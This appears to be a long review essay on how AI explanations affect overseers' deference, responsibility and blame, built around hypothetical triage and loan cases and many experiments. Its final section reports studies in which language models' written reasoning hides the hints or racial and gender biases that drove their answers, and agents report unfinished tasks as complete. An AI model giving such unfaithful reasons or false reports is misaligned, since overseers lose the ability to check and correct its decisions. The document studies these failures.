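The timing of an explanation and the options open to the person who receives it therefore matter as much as its content. If the nurse learns during her thirty seconds that the man's age decided against him, she can still give him the bed. If she learns it the next morning, she can change her questionnaire or ask the hospital to change the rule. If she can do none of these things, a moving account of what was at stake might well make her feel more responsible, but it would add to her distress without making any patient safer. It could also help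 the hospital conceal the control gap, because an overseer who says she feels responsible makes the system look well supervised.

Felt responsibility still matters, because many kinds of control only work if somebody uses them. In the firefighting experiment, participants often left sensitive decisions to the robot even though they could have taken over. An explanation that reminds people what is at stake may encourage them to step in, provided they already have real options. But a nurse who can intervene and feels the decision is hers may still leave it unchanged because the AI has convinced her it is right.

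## When people defer to an AI's moral reasons

An AI's moral argument may convince the nurse, but it may also let her avoid deciding for herself. She would then leave the bed with the woman because the AI had given her an acceptable answer to a painful question. This is deference, which means adopting the AI's judgment instead of forming her own. If moral explanations encourage deference, they could make an overseer feel less responsible, even if they tell her a lot about the patients.

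### Advice with and without an argument

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether people follow a chatbot's moral advice because of its arguments. In May 2023, 1,269 members of an American online panel considered the "bridge" version of the trolley dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone could stop it by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path, which would kill him. Utilitarians tend to favor saving the greater number, while Kantians object to using a person merely as a means. Most people think it would be wrong to push him.

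Participants read a piece of advice before they said whether pushing the stranger was right. The advice came from ChatGPT, which in December 2022 had given contradictory answers to differently worded versions of the same question. The researchers chose one answer in favor of sacrificing one life to save five and one against it. Each contained a sentence of clear advice and several more of argument. The researchers deleted the argument for about half of the participants. They also told about half that the advice came from ChatGPT, and the rest that it came from a moral advisor.

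| Advisor | Argument | Judged pushing right when advised to push | Judged pushing right when advised not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

People mostly judged as the advice suggested, and adding an argument made no significant difference in any of the four comparisons. Averaged over the two advisors, the gap between people given opposite advice was 50 points with an argument and 56.5 points without one. With about 160 people in each group, the margin of error on this 6.5-point drop is roughly 9 points either way. The arguments may have had no effect or even weakened the advice, but they are unlikely to have widened the gap by more than about 3 points.

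Reasons may still matter in other cases. Anyone who reads "push him" can work out the argument for herself, because the bridge case has no hidden facts and the only question is whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The nurse would find it harder to guess why an AI preferred one patient to another. The results also describe only people who could say afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was.

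### An escape from the dilemma

Krügel and colleagues think that advice offers people an easy way out of a moral dilemma. They argue that choosing between two bad options is distressing, so people welcome any answer and look for a justification afterwards. The published version, *Justification optional*, says more cautiously that advice "might offer" an easy escape.

The caution is appropriate because the experiment measured which judgment people gave, not why they gave it. It didn't measure distress, so it can't show that advice reduced it. Some participants may have felt relieved. Others may have been undecided and treated the advice as one more opinion, or assumed that it reflected what most people think, much as some of the triage professionals did with their AI's recommendations. Because everyone received advice, we also don't know how many would have reached the same judgment without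 it.

The evidence that people justify their decisions after the fact can also be interpreted another way. Participants rated the plausibility of the advice and the moral authority of the advisor from 0 to 6. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it was from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who thought it was from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79), although the wording was identical. They also rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower (2.79 against 3.19). Krügel and colleagues infer that people who had followed a chatbot made up for its lack of authority by persuading themselves that its advice was plausible.

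They reject the opposite explanation, that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible, arguing that random assignment should have made the groups alike. But random assignment only makes the full groups alike, not the followers within each group. If people demand more of a chatbot before following it, its followers will mostly be people who were impressed by the advice. Across all participants who read an argument, plausibility differed by only 0.19 (3.95 against 3.76), as this explanation predicts.

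The researchers didn't ask participants whether they felt responsible, and because the case was imaginary, participants had little to feel responsible for. To find out whether advice makes people feel less responsible, researchers would have to advise only some participants, have all of them make a choice with real consequences, and ask how responsible they feel for those consequences.

### Opening the explanation

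Participants in the bridge experiment saw the argument without asking for it. But overseers often have to ask for an explanation, as the triage professionals did when their AI decided alone, and they may prefer not to. Hüholt studied who asks in two experiments, with 393 and 492 people. Participants watched an AI make a decision in either a moral case modeled on the trolley dilemma or a matching neutral case in which only property was at risk. They could then choose whether to see an explanation.

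Demand for explanations was high on average, and participants who were curious or wanted to reach an accurate judgment were more likely to ask for one. But in moral cases, people also expected more anxiety and inner conflict from reading an explanation, and were more motivated to protect their existing views. Those who wanted to protect their views were less likely to ask, particularly when they would have decided differently from the AI.

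So people may want an AI's reasons least when they disagree with it, which may also be when they need them most. But the triage professionals mainly asked for explanations when the AI's decision surprised them, so disagreement apparently doesn't deter everyone. It may deter people who want to defend their own answer more than people who want to find the right one. Hüholt measured these motives with questionnaires and did not assign them at random, so they may not have caused people to avoid explanations. She says the pattern only suggests selective engagement.

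Many studies examine people who avoid free and useful information. Some patients decline to learn the results of medical tests, and investors check their portfolios less often when the market is down. Hüholt also discusses experiments on "moral wiggle room", in which people sometimes choose ignorance because it lets them act selfishly and still think well of themselves. According to her review, people avoid information because it may threaten a belief they value, oblige them to do something difficult, or make them feel bad.

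All three could apply to the nurse. An explanation might show her that the man is about to lose his bed because she ticked "patients below 60", which would be hard to reconcile with her view of herself as fair. It would also be upsetting, and it might oblige her to take over with twenty seconds left. Hüholt's participants had no such obligation, because the explanation could not affect any outcome. The nurse may therefore be more tempted to avoid the explanation, but it would also be more useful on the ward, which is a reason to open it.

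Hüholt's questionnaires covered anxiety, curiosity, motives and moral conviction, but not felt responsibility. Avoiding an explanation doesn't show that people don't feel responsible. A nurse who thinks the assignment is entirely the machine's decision has little to fear from reading about it, so a nurse who avoids the explanation may already suspect that the decision is hers.

### Reading the explanation

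People may not read the explanations they are given. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to compare different ways of presenting explanations in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, but they noticed that many participants spent very little time on the explanations, so they analyzed that instead.

The 283 people in the analysis each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The stated purpose was to offer help to those who needed it most. Participants saw a student's grades, family background and debts, made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some got no explanation of the suggestion. The others saw which facts had mattered most to the AI's prediction, shown with colored highlighting, a bar chart or text.

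In the later part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. People probably read explanations more often than this suggests, because this was the easiest of the 15 cases, the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and someone who noticed the instruction might have ignored it as an error. The researchers concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well.

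The decision times support a similar conclusion and are easier to interpret. In 45% of cases, participants made their final choice within five seconds of seeing the AI's suggestion. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spending less time on cases of agreement is a reasonable way for an overseer to save effort, but it means that mistakes the overseer shares with the AI get the least scrutiny. If the nurse and the AI both undervalue older patients, she will agree with its assignments and have no reason to read its explanations.

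Longer explanations took more time and changed more minds. When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, the odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. For a person with a 36% chance of switching without an explanation, the text would raise that chance to 79%, a little more than double. Spillner and colleagues describe people as 6.5 times "as likely" to switch, but that figure compares odds, not probabilities.

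Changing one's mind is only useful if the AI is right. The AI in this study was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and participants switched to its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI who read a text, the difference almost disappeared:

| Participants whose first choice differed from the AI's | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
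|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, experience with AI | 51% | 37% |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% |

The researchers did not test the differences between these subgroups, and some of them are probably small. Overall, the AI's help raised the share of correct answers from 65.5% to 72.3%. Participants would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion unread, since the AI was right 73% of the time. The questionnaire covered trust but not responsibility.

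### Explanations that lend weight to mistakes

An explanation can make an AI's mistake easier to find and also harder to reject. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Saarland University in which 218 participants rated how well six applicants fitted a job as an insurance and finance clerk, from 0 to 100%. They saw each applicant's CV and the AI's rating. Three of the AI's ratings were accurate according to an earlier panel of psychology graduate students, and three were 40 points too low.

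Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had raised or lowered the rating. For the inaccurate ratings, the researchers distorted the chart in the same direction. One applicant had an above-average final grade and spoke fluent English, but the chart showed both counting against her, so anyone who compared it with the CV could see that something was wrong.

The charts should have made the AI's errors more obvious, but people who saw them stayed closer to its inaccurate ratings than people who saw no charts, even though they said they understood the AI better (3.04 against 2.58 out of 5). For accurate ratings, the charts made no significant difference. On average, participants' ratings still differed from the AI's more when it was wrong (27 points) than when it was right (15 points).

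The researchers had predicted the opposite, and the finding comes from an exploratory analysis. They report a p-value below 0.001 for the interaction between explanations and accuracy, but their test statistic, F(1, 216) = 7.40, corresponds to about 0.007. That would be fairly strong evidence from a single planned test, but it is weaker for a pattern found while exploring. The researchers suggest that merely having an explanation available makes a system look trustworthy, or that people stop checking an output when they feel they understand it.

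Hunsicker and colleagues also asked who was responsible for performance in the task and for its consequences, on a scale from 0 ("Me") to 11 ("The algorithm"). They don't report the answers, but they have published the data. Participants were randomly assigned to get explanations or not, so comparing the two groups' answers would show whether feature explanations lead people to assign more responsibility to themselves or to the algorithm. However, the scale doesn't let people hold both fully responsible.

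### Giving the AI credit for a decision

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, also published in 2026, did analyze responsibility. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI then recommended an answer, and about half of the participants saw which features had influenced the recommendation. The researchers had tampered with the inputs so that the AI was wrong half of the time. Across the 12 cars, participants on average abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one once and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times, so the AI made their answers slightly less accurate overall.

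Afterwards, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers fitted a statistical model that connects these ratings with behavior. In it, people who found the AI more transparent were directly less likely to adopt wrong advice (−0.255). But they also gave the AI more responsibility and trusted its competence more, and both went with adopting more wrong advice (0.217 through responsibility, 0.211 through trust). The three effects add up to:

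−0.255 + 0.217 + 0.211 = 0.173

People who found the AI more transparent adopted wrong advice slightly more often overall. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency "shifts responsibility attribution toward the AI" and that this makes people less careful.

The experiment gives this conclusion little support, because only the explanations were randomly assigned. Their correlation with the responsibility ratings was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance with 200 people (p is about 0.16). The stronger correlations are between answers to a single questionnaire that participants filled in after the task. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI may call it transparent, competent and responsible without any of these opinions causing the others. Someone who followed the AI throughout the task may also credit it with the outcome because they followed it.

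The wording of the questions is also a problem. Participants rated statements such as "The AI should get credit for most of what was accomplished on this task". Their ratings show how much responsibility they attributed to the AI, and this is mostly causal responsibility, since a person can agree simply because the AI supplied most of the answers. The researchers argue that giving responsibility to the AI relieves users of the need to justify themselves, but they did not ask users how responsible they felt. Even if they had, the answers might not apply to a hospital, because the task was about car prices and nobody could get hurt.

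### Leaving out the recommendation

If people take an AI's answer and pay little attention to its reasons, one remedy is for the AI to give reasons but no answer. Krügel and colleagues removed the argument and kept the recommendation. It would be just as informative to test the reverse, with ChatGPT presenting the cases for and against pushing the stranger and leaving the judgment to the reader. This would not give relief to readers who only wanted to escape the dilemma.

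The consequence explanations in the firefighting experiment were similar, but an argument for each side also says why a result should matter. Giving people both arguments might still help less than one would hope. Hüholt reviews classic psychological research in which people interpreted balanced evidence as support for what they already believed, and sometimes became more convinced of it. The nurse might read both arguments, accept the one she already agreed with and dismiss the other. She would still be making her own choice, but without examining it much.

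An AI could also ask the nurse questions before her shift, such as whether she would still favor the younger patient if the older one had waited for hours or had a better chance of survival. To answer, she would have to think about what she values. Spillner and colleagues consider, but have not tested, a related design in which users explain their own decision and the AI helps them analyze how individual facts might change the outcome, without revealing its own suggestion.

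Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which designs that made people judge before seeing the AI's answer reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though participants liked them less. Still, many participants in the student and car-price experiments gave up a correct answer they had already committed to. In the student experiment, people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to switch, which helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when it is right.

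Matschak and colleagues propose, but did not test, two further safeguards aimed at responsibility. A system could remind users that the final decision is theirs, or require them to explain why they accepted its reasoning and changed their minds. The reminder seems unpromising, since a similar message had little effect on the triage professionals. A written justification demands more, and would show whether a person has reasons of her own or only repeats the AI's. But with thirty seconds per patient, the nurse would have to write it afterward, too late to help the man.

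A chatbot could also refuse to give moral advice. Krügel and colleagues note that later versions of ChatGPT recognized the trolley dilemma and no longer took a side. But many everyday decisions have a moral side that a chatbot may not recognize, and one that refused to help with all of them would be of little use. They therefore recommend teaching people ethics. They believe many users are easy to influence because they lack firm convictions, but their experiment did not measure how firm anyone's convictions were. If they are right, people with settled views on the bridge case should be harder to sway. A study could test this by asking participants a few questions before giving them the advice.

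## How explanations change who gets blamed

The dead man's family may hear the AI's explanation too. If the hospital tells them that the bed went to another patient because that patient was under 60, they could blame the nurse, the hospital, the software company or the AI, whether or not the nurse feels responsible. Supporters of explainable AI hope that explanations will help trace responsibility back to people. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that explanations may have the opposite effect.

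### An AI that seems to have reasons

The argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, which says we blame people for acting on reasons that fall short of what we can expect from each other. People who ask why an algorithm made a decision expect to hear its reasons, so an AI that answers seems to act for reasons, and people can blame it if those reasons are bad. The AI may also seem to have acted intentionally, because people think intentional acts come from beliefs and desires. They assign more blame for harm that seems intentional. People also tend to overestimate the abilities of systems that explain themselves, and they blame those who seem able to prevent harm. A family harmed by the decision might then direct their anger at a machine that can neither suffer nor pay compensation, and overlook the company that built it.

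Lima and colleagues also worry about the people a decision affects, whom they call "patients". A counterfactual explanation is supposed to help these people contest the decision or change something before the next one. They therefore seem to understand and control the system, roughly as the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires, but often they don't have that control. A loan applicant who learns that she had too little collateral usually can't do anything about it, though others may now blame her for the rejection. In Herbert's company, April might learn that the system would have recommended her if she had been less attractive to other employers, but she can't undo the degree that makes her attractive to them.

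Both mistakes would suit the developers, who decide what an explanation contains and could use it to emphasize the role of the algorithm or the applicant. Lima and colleagues connect this with "agency laundering", in which people use an algorithm to distance themselves from a morally suspect act. They recommend systems that people can understand from the start over opaque ones whose decisions are explained afterwards, and they want binding regulation. They note only briefly that users are close to the harm and may absorb blame that belongs to the developers, as the nurse might.

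The evidence for this argument initially came mostly from research on blame in general and on AI systems that gave no explanations. Three of the four researchers who made the argument tested part of it the following year.

### Explanations in a hiring firm and a hospital

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) had 1,153 US residents read short stories about someone called Taylor. In the first study, with 209 people, a technology firm's AI rejects her application for a software developer job. In the second and third, with 406 and 538 people, a hospital's AI decides that Taylor's case is not critical, although the symptoms suggest a heart attack or, in some versions of the third study, kidney failure. Taylor waits eight hours and then either gets medication or dies.

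Participants read one of three versions. In one, the AI gave no explanation. In another, it gave an ordinary one, such as that Taylor lacked experience or had no pre-existing conditions. In the last, the explanation was openly discriminatory: the AI had decided as it did because Taylor was a woman or, in part of the third study, African American. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and its user deserved, from 0 to 6. The averages were:

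| Study | Who was blamed | No explanation | Ordinary explanation | Discriminatory explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, hiring | AI | 3.25 | 2.68 | 3.18 |
| | Developer | 3.51 | 3.78 | 5.25 |
| | Firm | 3.91 | 3.90 | 5.07 |
| 2, hospital | AI | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.71 |
| | Developer | 4.27 | 3.96 | 4.96 |
| | Hospital | 4.74 | 4.54 | 5.06 |
| 3, hospital | AI | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.17 |
| | Developer | 3.88 | 4.02 | 4.88 |
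| | Hospital | 4.65 | 4.69 | 4.93 |

An ordinary explanation did not significantly change how much blame anyone received in any of the studies, although participants clearly noticed that the AI had explained itself. According to the 2022 argument, an AI that explains itself should get more blame and its developer should get less. Averaged over the three studies, with more weight for the larger ones, the AI got about 0.2 points less blame when it explained itself. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, so a real increase of more than about 0.1 points is unlikely. The developer's blame changed by almost exactly zero.

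The discriminatory explanations raised blame for the developer by 0.7 to 1.7 points compared with no explanation. They also raised blame for the user by 1.2 points in the first study, but by only about 0.3 points in the other two, where the difference was not significant on its own. Blame for the hospital had less room to rise because people already blamed it heavily when the AI gave no explanation.

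People hardly changed how much they blamed the AI even when it gave a sexist or racist reason. This is a bigger problem for the 2022 argument than the null result for ordinary explanations. If people blamed an AI because it seemed to act for reasons, a terrible reason should have made them blame it more. Instead they blamed the people who had built it. Lima and colleagues suggest that people don't think a machine has the kind of mind that could be prejudiced. The family on the ward might likewise hear that the AI decided against the man because of his age and conclude that somebody had programmed it to favor the young.

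However, the discriminatory explanation also revealed that Taylor had suffered discrimination, while participants who read no explanation did not know why the AI had decided against her. The extra blame may therefore be a response to the discrimination, which people might have blamed just as much if a journalist had uncovered it. A fourth group that learned about the discrimination from another source, with no explanation from the AI, would show whether it matters that the AI itself gave the reason.

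### What is left of the 2022 argument

The 2023 experiments count against the claim that explaining a decision is enough to make an AI a scapegoat. They do not test the claim about the people a decision affects, because nobody asked how much Taylor was to blame. They also leave open whether developers could use explanations to deceive. A developer whose system discriminates has a motive to make it cite a lack of experience instead, since the honest explanation would attract much more blame. But in these studies, developers received no less blame when the system gave a harmless-sounding explanation than when it gave none.

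When the researchers grouped participants by how they justified their rating of the AI, those who pointed to the AI's own role blamed the developer slightly more than others did. People do not seem to divide up a fixed amount of blame, so a family furious with the software may be furious with the company as well.

Lima and colleagues conclude that blame for an AI depends mainly on whether people think a machine can be blamed at all. Their statistical model accounts for about 44% of the variation in blame for the AI when it includes participants' justifications, compared with 3% when it doesn't. This is weaker evidence than it seems because some justifications nearly restate the ratings. People who wrote statements such as "the system is to blame" gave high ratings, while those who wrote that software cannot be blamed gave low ones. People's attitudes may well come before their blame judgments,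 but asking about those attitudes before presenting the story would be a better test.

Taylor's death affected blame for the hospital more than any explanation did, adding about 0.8 points in both hospital studies. Whether she lived or died, the hospital had done the same thing: it left her waiting for eight hours on the AI's advice. If the man on the nurse's ward had survived the night, his family would probably have blamed the nurse less for the same thirty seconds.

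The "user" in all three studies was an organization, and the AI made the decision alone, with no employee watching or able to intervene. We can therefore learn little from the results about blame for an individual overseer. Kim and Hinds (2006) came closer to that case in an older paper on robots, *Who Should I Blame?*, which studied how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect blame. According to Lima and colleagues, Kim and Hinds found that people blamed users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake. This does not necessarily contradict the later experiments, because explaining a mistake can excuse the people nearby in a way that giving a reason for rejecting Taylor does not.

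An overseer's formal role may affect blame more than the machine's explanations do. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan told some participants that a robot was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. These participants usually blamed the robot, according to NC State, the researchers' university. Gillan said employers may have to choose between efficient robots that get blamed for errors and simpler tools whose human operators are easier to hold accountable. The third Taylor study was also designed to vary autonomy. Some people were told that the AI had learned without explicit rules from its developers, but this barely changed how much control they thought the developers had.

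### Wanting a justification anyway

People care about explanations even if explanations hardly affect blame. Of the eight notions of responsibility in the 2021 bail surveys, participants agreed most strongly that the agent should justify its advice or decision. They agreed least that it should be blamed or have to pay compensation.

Lima and colleagues based the stories on COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend or miss their court date. Each participant read about eight defendants, four with an AI and four with a human in the same role. The AI or human advised a judge in the first survey and made the decision in the second. People expected slightly more justification from a human advisor than from an AI advisor, a difference of 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was no longer significant when the AI or human made the decision. People therefore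 seem to expect about as much justification from an AI that makes the decision as from a human judge.

The demand for a justification was also separate from blame in the ratings. People who blamed an agent more also tended to see it as the cause of the outcome and to think it should pay compensation. Ratings of tasks, duties, skills and authority formed another cluster. The demand for a justification belonged to neither cluster, so someone can want to hear an AI's reasons without deciding that it did anything wrong. The family might want an explanation simply to understand why he died.

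The surveys can't show what would satisfy that demand, because neither the AI nor the humans in the stories gave any reasons. Participants could also easily agree that a decision about someone's freedom should come with a justification, since they didn't have to give up anything for it, such as speed or accuracy. The first survey asked only about the advisor, not about the judge, who always followed the advice. Like the nurse, the judge had the final say and let the AI's choice stand.

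### Blaming oneself for a poisonous mushroom

In two online experiments reported in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Mara and colleagues, 2024), participants looked at photographs of mushrooms and decided which ones to pick, with help from an AI app called Forestly. Afterwards they imagined that they had trusted the app about a mushroom and given the mushroom to a friend, who then had nausea, vomiting and diarrhea. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they blamed the AI and themselves.

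In the first experiment, about half of the 410 participants saw only the app's classification. The others also saw explanations, which showed some similar pictures and the parts of the photograph that had influenced the classification. They blamed the AI less than the first group did (3.72 against 4.15), a small but significant difference. They also blamed themselves slightly more (5.53 against 5.34), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

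The researchers considered two ways in which explanations might reduce blame for the AI. Explanations might change how much the AI seems to have a mind of its own. They might also show users signs of a mistake, such as a highlighted patch of grass, which would make it harder to use the app as a scapegoat. If the second idea is right, blame should shift from the AI to the user.

The second experiment, with 501 people, tested three kinds of visual explanation separately and found no significant effect on blame for either the AI or oneself. Leichtmann and colleagues describe this as a failure to replicate the first result. The evidence against the first result is fairly weak, because all three groups with explanations blamed the AI a little less than the control group did and themselves a little more, and none of the three comparisons rules out an effect as large as the original one. The clearest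 difference in self-blame was between people who saw similar pictures and the control group (4.95 against 4.61), but it was not significant after a correction for testing several groups.

Participants in the second experiment also rated whether they could have recognized that the classification was wrong. Those who thought they could have blamed themselves more, which is consistent with the control condition. But the correlation was only 0.17, so this belief accounts for about 3% of the variation in self-blame. Self-blame correlated slightly more strongly with how serious people considered the poisoning (0.25). Participants rated their blame before answering the question about recognizing the error, so some may have first decided that they were guilty and then concluded that they should have noticed.

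This correlation does not show that explanations make people feel able to catch mistakes. Showing that would require comparing the answers of people who saw explanations with those of people who did not. The researchers do not report this comparison, although their data are public. The story also didn't show participants the poisonous mushroom or the app's explanation of it, so they had to guess whether there would have been anything to notice. The nurse wouldn't have to guess, because she or a lawyer could look up what had been on her screen.

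Scapegoating was rare. People who blamed the AI more did not blame themselves any less (correlation 0.01), but they did tend to blame its developers more (correlation 0.63). People probably think of an app and the company behind it as more or less one party, which fits the finding that blame for the AI did not reduce blame for Taylor's developers. The link is unlikely to come from some people giving everyone high ratings, because that would also have linked blame for the AI with self-blame.

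Even the poisoned friend received an average blame rating of 3.70, well above the minimum of 1. One participant wrote that the friend, whom the story had described as a mushroom enthusiast, "should have checked what he eats". So people assign some blame to those who suffer from an AI's mistake, a concern raised in the 2022 argument, but there is no evidence here that explanations increase that blame.

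The mushroom study's results also fit poorly with the proposal in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) that people blame AI systems because they believe the systems can have guilty states of mind. People who considered the AI responsible for its actions did blame it more (0.30), and they were also more likely to think that it had a mind, free will and intentions. Leichtmann and colleagues infer from this an indirect connection between blame and belief in the AI's mind. But the direct correlations between blaming the AI and believing it had a mind, free will or intentions were all between 0.01 and 0.09. Hardly anyone thought the app had a mind, so a more humanlike system might produce a different result.

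### Explaining and justifying

Highlighted pixels and a missing year of experience are poor examples of moral explanation because they show what influenced a decision without defending it. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, that compared mere explanations with justifications, which also included the norms and values the robot's action upheld. The robots had to violate one norm to follow another, so some people were bound to disapprove.

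Justifications reduced this disapproval and restored trust in the robot more than mere explanations did, even among people who thought it had made the wrong choice. The justifications did not remove all blame. The researchers conclude that people still blamed the robot for the particular action while appreciating its general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

On the ward, "she is below 60" would be an explanation. The hospital would be justifying the decision if it added that she had more years of life to lose, and that the ward tries to save as many years as possible when beds run out. The man's family might still believe that the first to arrive should get the bed, but see that the decision served a value they recognize. They might then blame the AI less, and perhaps its developers too, if people think of the two together. It is harder to predict how they would judge the nurse. They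 might blame her less for the same reason, or they might think she was given a clear moral argument and didn't question it.

A justification that lowers blame is welcome only if the decision deserves it. A persuasive defense would help the company behind a badly designed triage rule as much as the company behind a good one. It would also help more than an ordinary explanation, which did not help the developers in Taylor's study. The defense must at least be believable, though. In a 2026 experiment, Vonasch studied an odd offer of a cookie together with two dollars. The robot or human making the offer explained that they had been eating cookies with friends. People found this reason implausible from a robot but not from a human. The less plausible they found it, the more they suspected bad intentions or hidden risks, and the less they trusted the robot. The experiment did not measure blame,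 but a triage AI that claimed to grieve for the man would probably not help the hospital.

The Taylor studies suggest that people who hear an explanation look for the humans who could have changed the decision. If so, whom they blame depends largely on which humans the explanation brings to mind. The hospital could truthfully give the family any of three reasons why the man lost the bed. If it said that the nurse had ticked "patients below 60", the family might blame the nurse. If it said that the engineers had decided how much that answer should count, they might blame the software company, and if it said that the unit had only one bed left, they might blame the hospital's management. No experiment described here has compared such explanations, and the nurse probably wouldn't choose which one the family hears.

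## What makes an explained decision accountable

Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an identified person who must justify a decision to someone able to ask questions and impose consequences. The dead man's family can blame the nurse even if nobody requires her to answer for what she did. An AI's explanation can be useful in such an arrangement, but it can't create one. The other requirements are easier to see in a bank than on the ward, because a loan officer usually has more than thirty seconds to decide.

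In an invented case, Omar, a plumber who has been self-employed for 14 months, asks his bank for a €12,000 loan to buy a van. An AI system recommends refusing him because he hasn't been self-employed for long enough. Ruth, a loan officer, passes on the refusal. At first the bank has no arrangements to support the explanation, and then it adds them one at a time.

### A name, the power to overrule, and time

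First, no one is named in the file as responsible for the decision. When Omar complains, the lending department tells him that the software decided, the software department says it only produces recommendations, and the vendor says the bank chose the settings. In 1996 Nissenbaum described this problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing, according to Devitt's chapter on military teams of humans and AI. The others are bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. If the bank puts Ruth's name on the file, Omar knows whom to ask, but she can answer only for receiving a recommendation and forwarding it.

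Now suppose Ruth has the authority to overrule the AI. If she lets its refusal stand, that is her decision, and she can answer for it. Without that authority, giving Omar her name only directs him to someone who can't help him. The bank also has to make the authority usable, which it fails to do if agreeing takes one click while overruling takes a manager's signature and counts against her targets.

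She also needs time. At 40 files an hour, she has 90 seconds for Omar's file, so she can answer for making the final decision but hardly for assessing his case. With twenty minutes, she could read his statements and discover that he did the same work as an employee for nine years. If she had that time and didn't read them, the failure would be her own.

Giving reviewers time doesn't guarantee their attention, though. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, and they spent less time and clicked less. If a bank buys more accurate software, Ruth may therefore use her twenty minutes less carefully. The bank could test this by occasionally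 putting a wrong recommendation in her files.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Ruth can now check the AI's reason. Omar has been self-employed for 14 months, and she agrees that this is too short. But suppose the system actually marked him down because of his neighborhood. Ruth can fairly answer only for her opinion about the 14 months, because nothing on her screen would have shown her that his neighborhood counted against him. Omar may wait ten months, apply again with a longer record, and get the same refusal.

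An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives made the difference to the decision. The bank can test this by resubmitting Omar's application with small changes. If the system still refuses him with 30 months of self-employment, but approves him with 14 months and a different address, the explanation was false. Someone has to run this test, because the explanation will look equally sensible whether or not it is faithful.

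Whether an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision matters more as banks and hospitals turn to language models, which produce fluent explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning written out before the answer included the hint. It did in about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that prompted it.

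Karvonen and Marks (2025) found the same problem in a task much closer to Ruth's. In *Race and Gender Bias As An Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild*, they had language models screen job applicants whose details suggested different races and genders. When the instructions included realistic information about the company, the models favored Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so Herbert could have read every explanation carefully and found nothing to object to.

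An example from arithmetic suggests how an AI can misdescribe the way it reached a decision without any intent to deceive. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how a smaller Anthropic model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned how to explain addition from human writing, separately from learning how to add. A model that refuses a loan could likewise give the reasons people usually write down for refusing one, whether or not those reasons led to its decision.

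Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, and a quiz with a planted hint differs greatly from a loan file, so the percentages may not carry over. The studies still show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of what drove an output. More recent evidence concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) in which agents reported completing tasks that the underlying systems showed were incomplete. A false report about an action is easier to catch than a false reason. Ruth can look up whether an agent requested Omar's tax return, but no document records why it recommended refusing him.

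Even a faithful explanation can leave out what matters most. Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that language models do well on neatly packaged ethical cases but struggle to pick out the morally relevant facts when these are buried among others. If Omar will lose a contract without the van but the system missed that fact, its explanation can describe its reasoning accurately without mentioning the contract. An explanation can also mislead by giving only some of the true reasons. Devitt worries that language models will persuade users with incomplete or simplified arguments, which she considers paternalistic because it intrudes on users' own deliberation.

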